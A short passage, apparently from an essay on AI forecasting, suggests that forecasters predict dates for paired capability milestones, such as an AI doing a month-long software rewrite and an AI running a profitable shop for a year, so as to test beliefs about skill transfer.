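Forecasters could get around the problem of units by predicting dates for matched pairs of rungs, such as an AI completing a month-long software rewrite and an AI running a shop at a profit for a year. Those who expect skills to carry over from one kind of work to the other should predict closer dates than those who don't. Events could settle that disagreement well before 2050.
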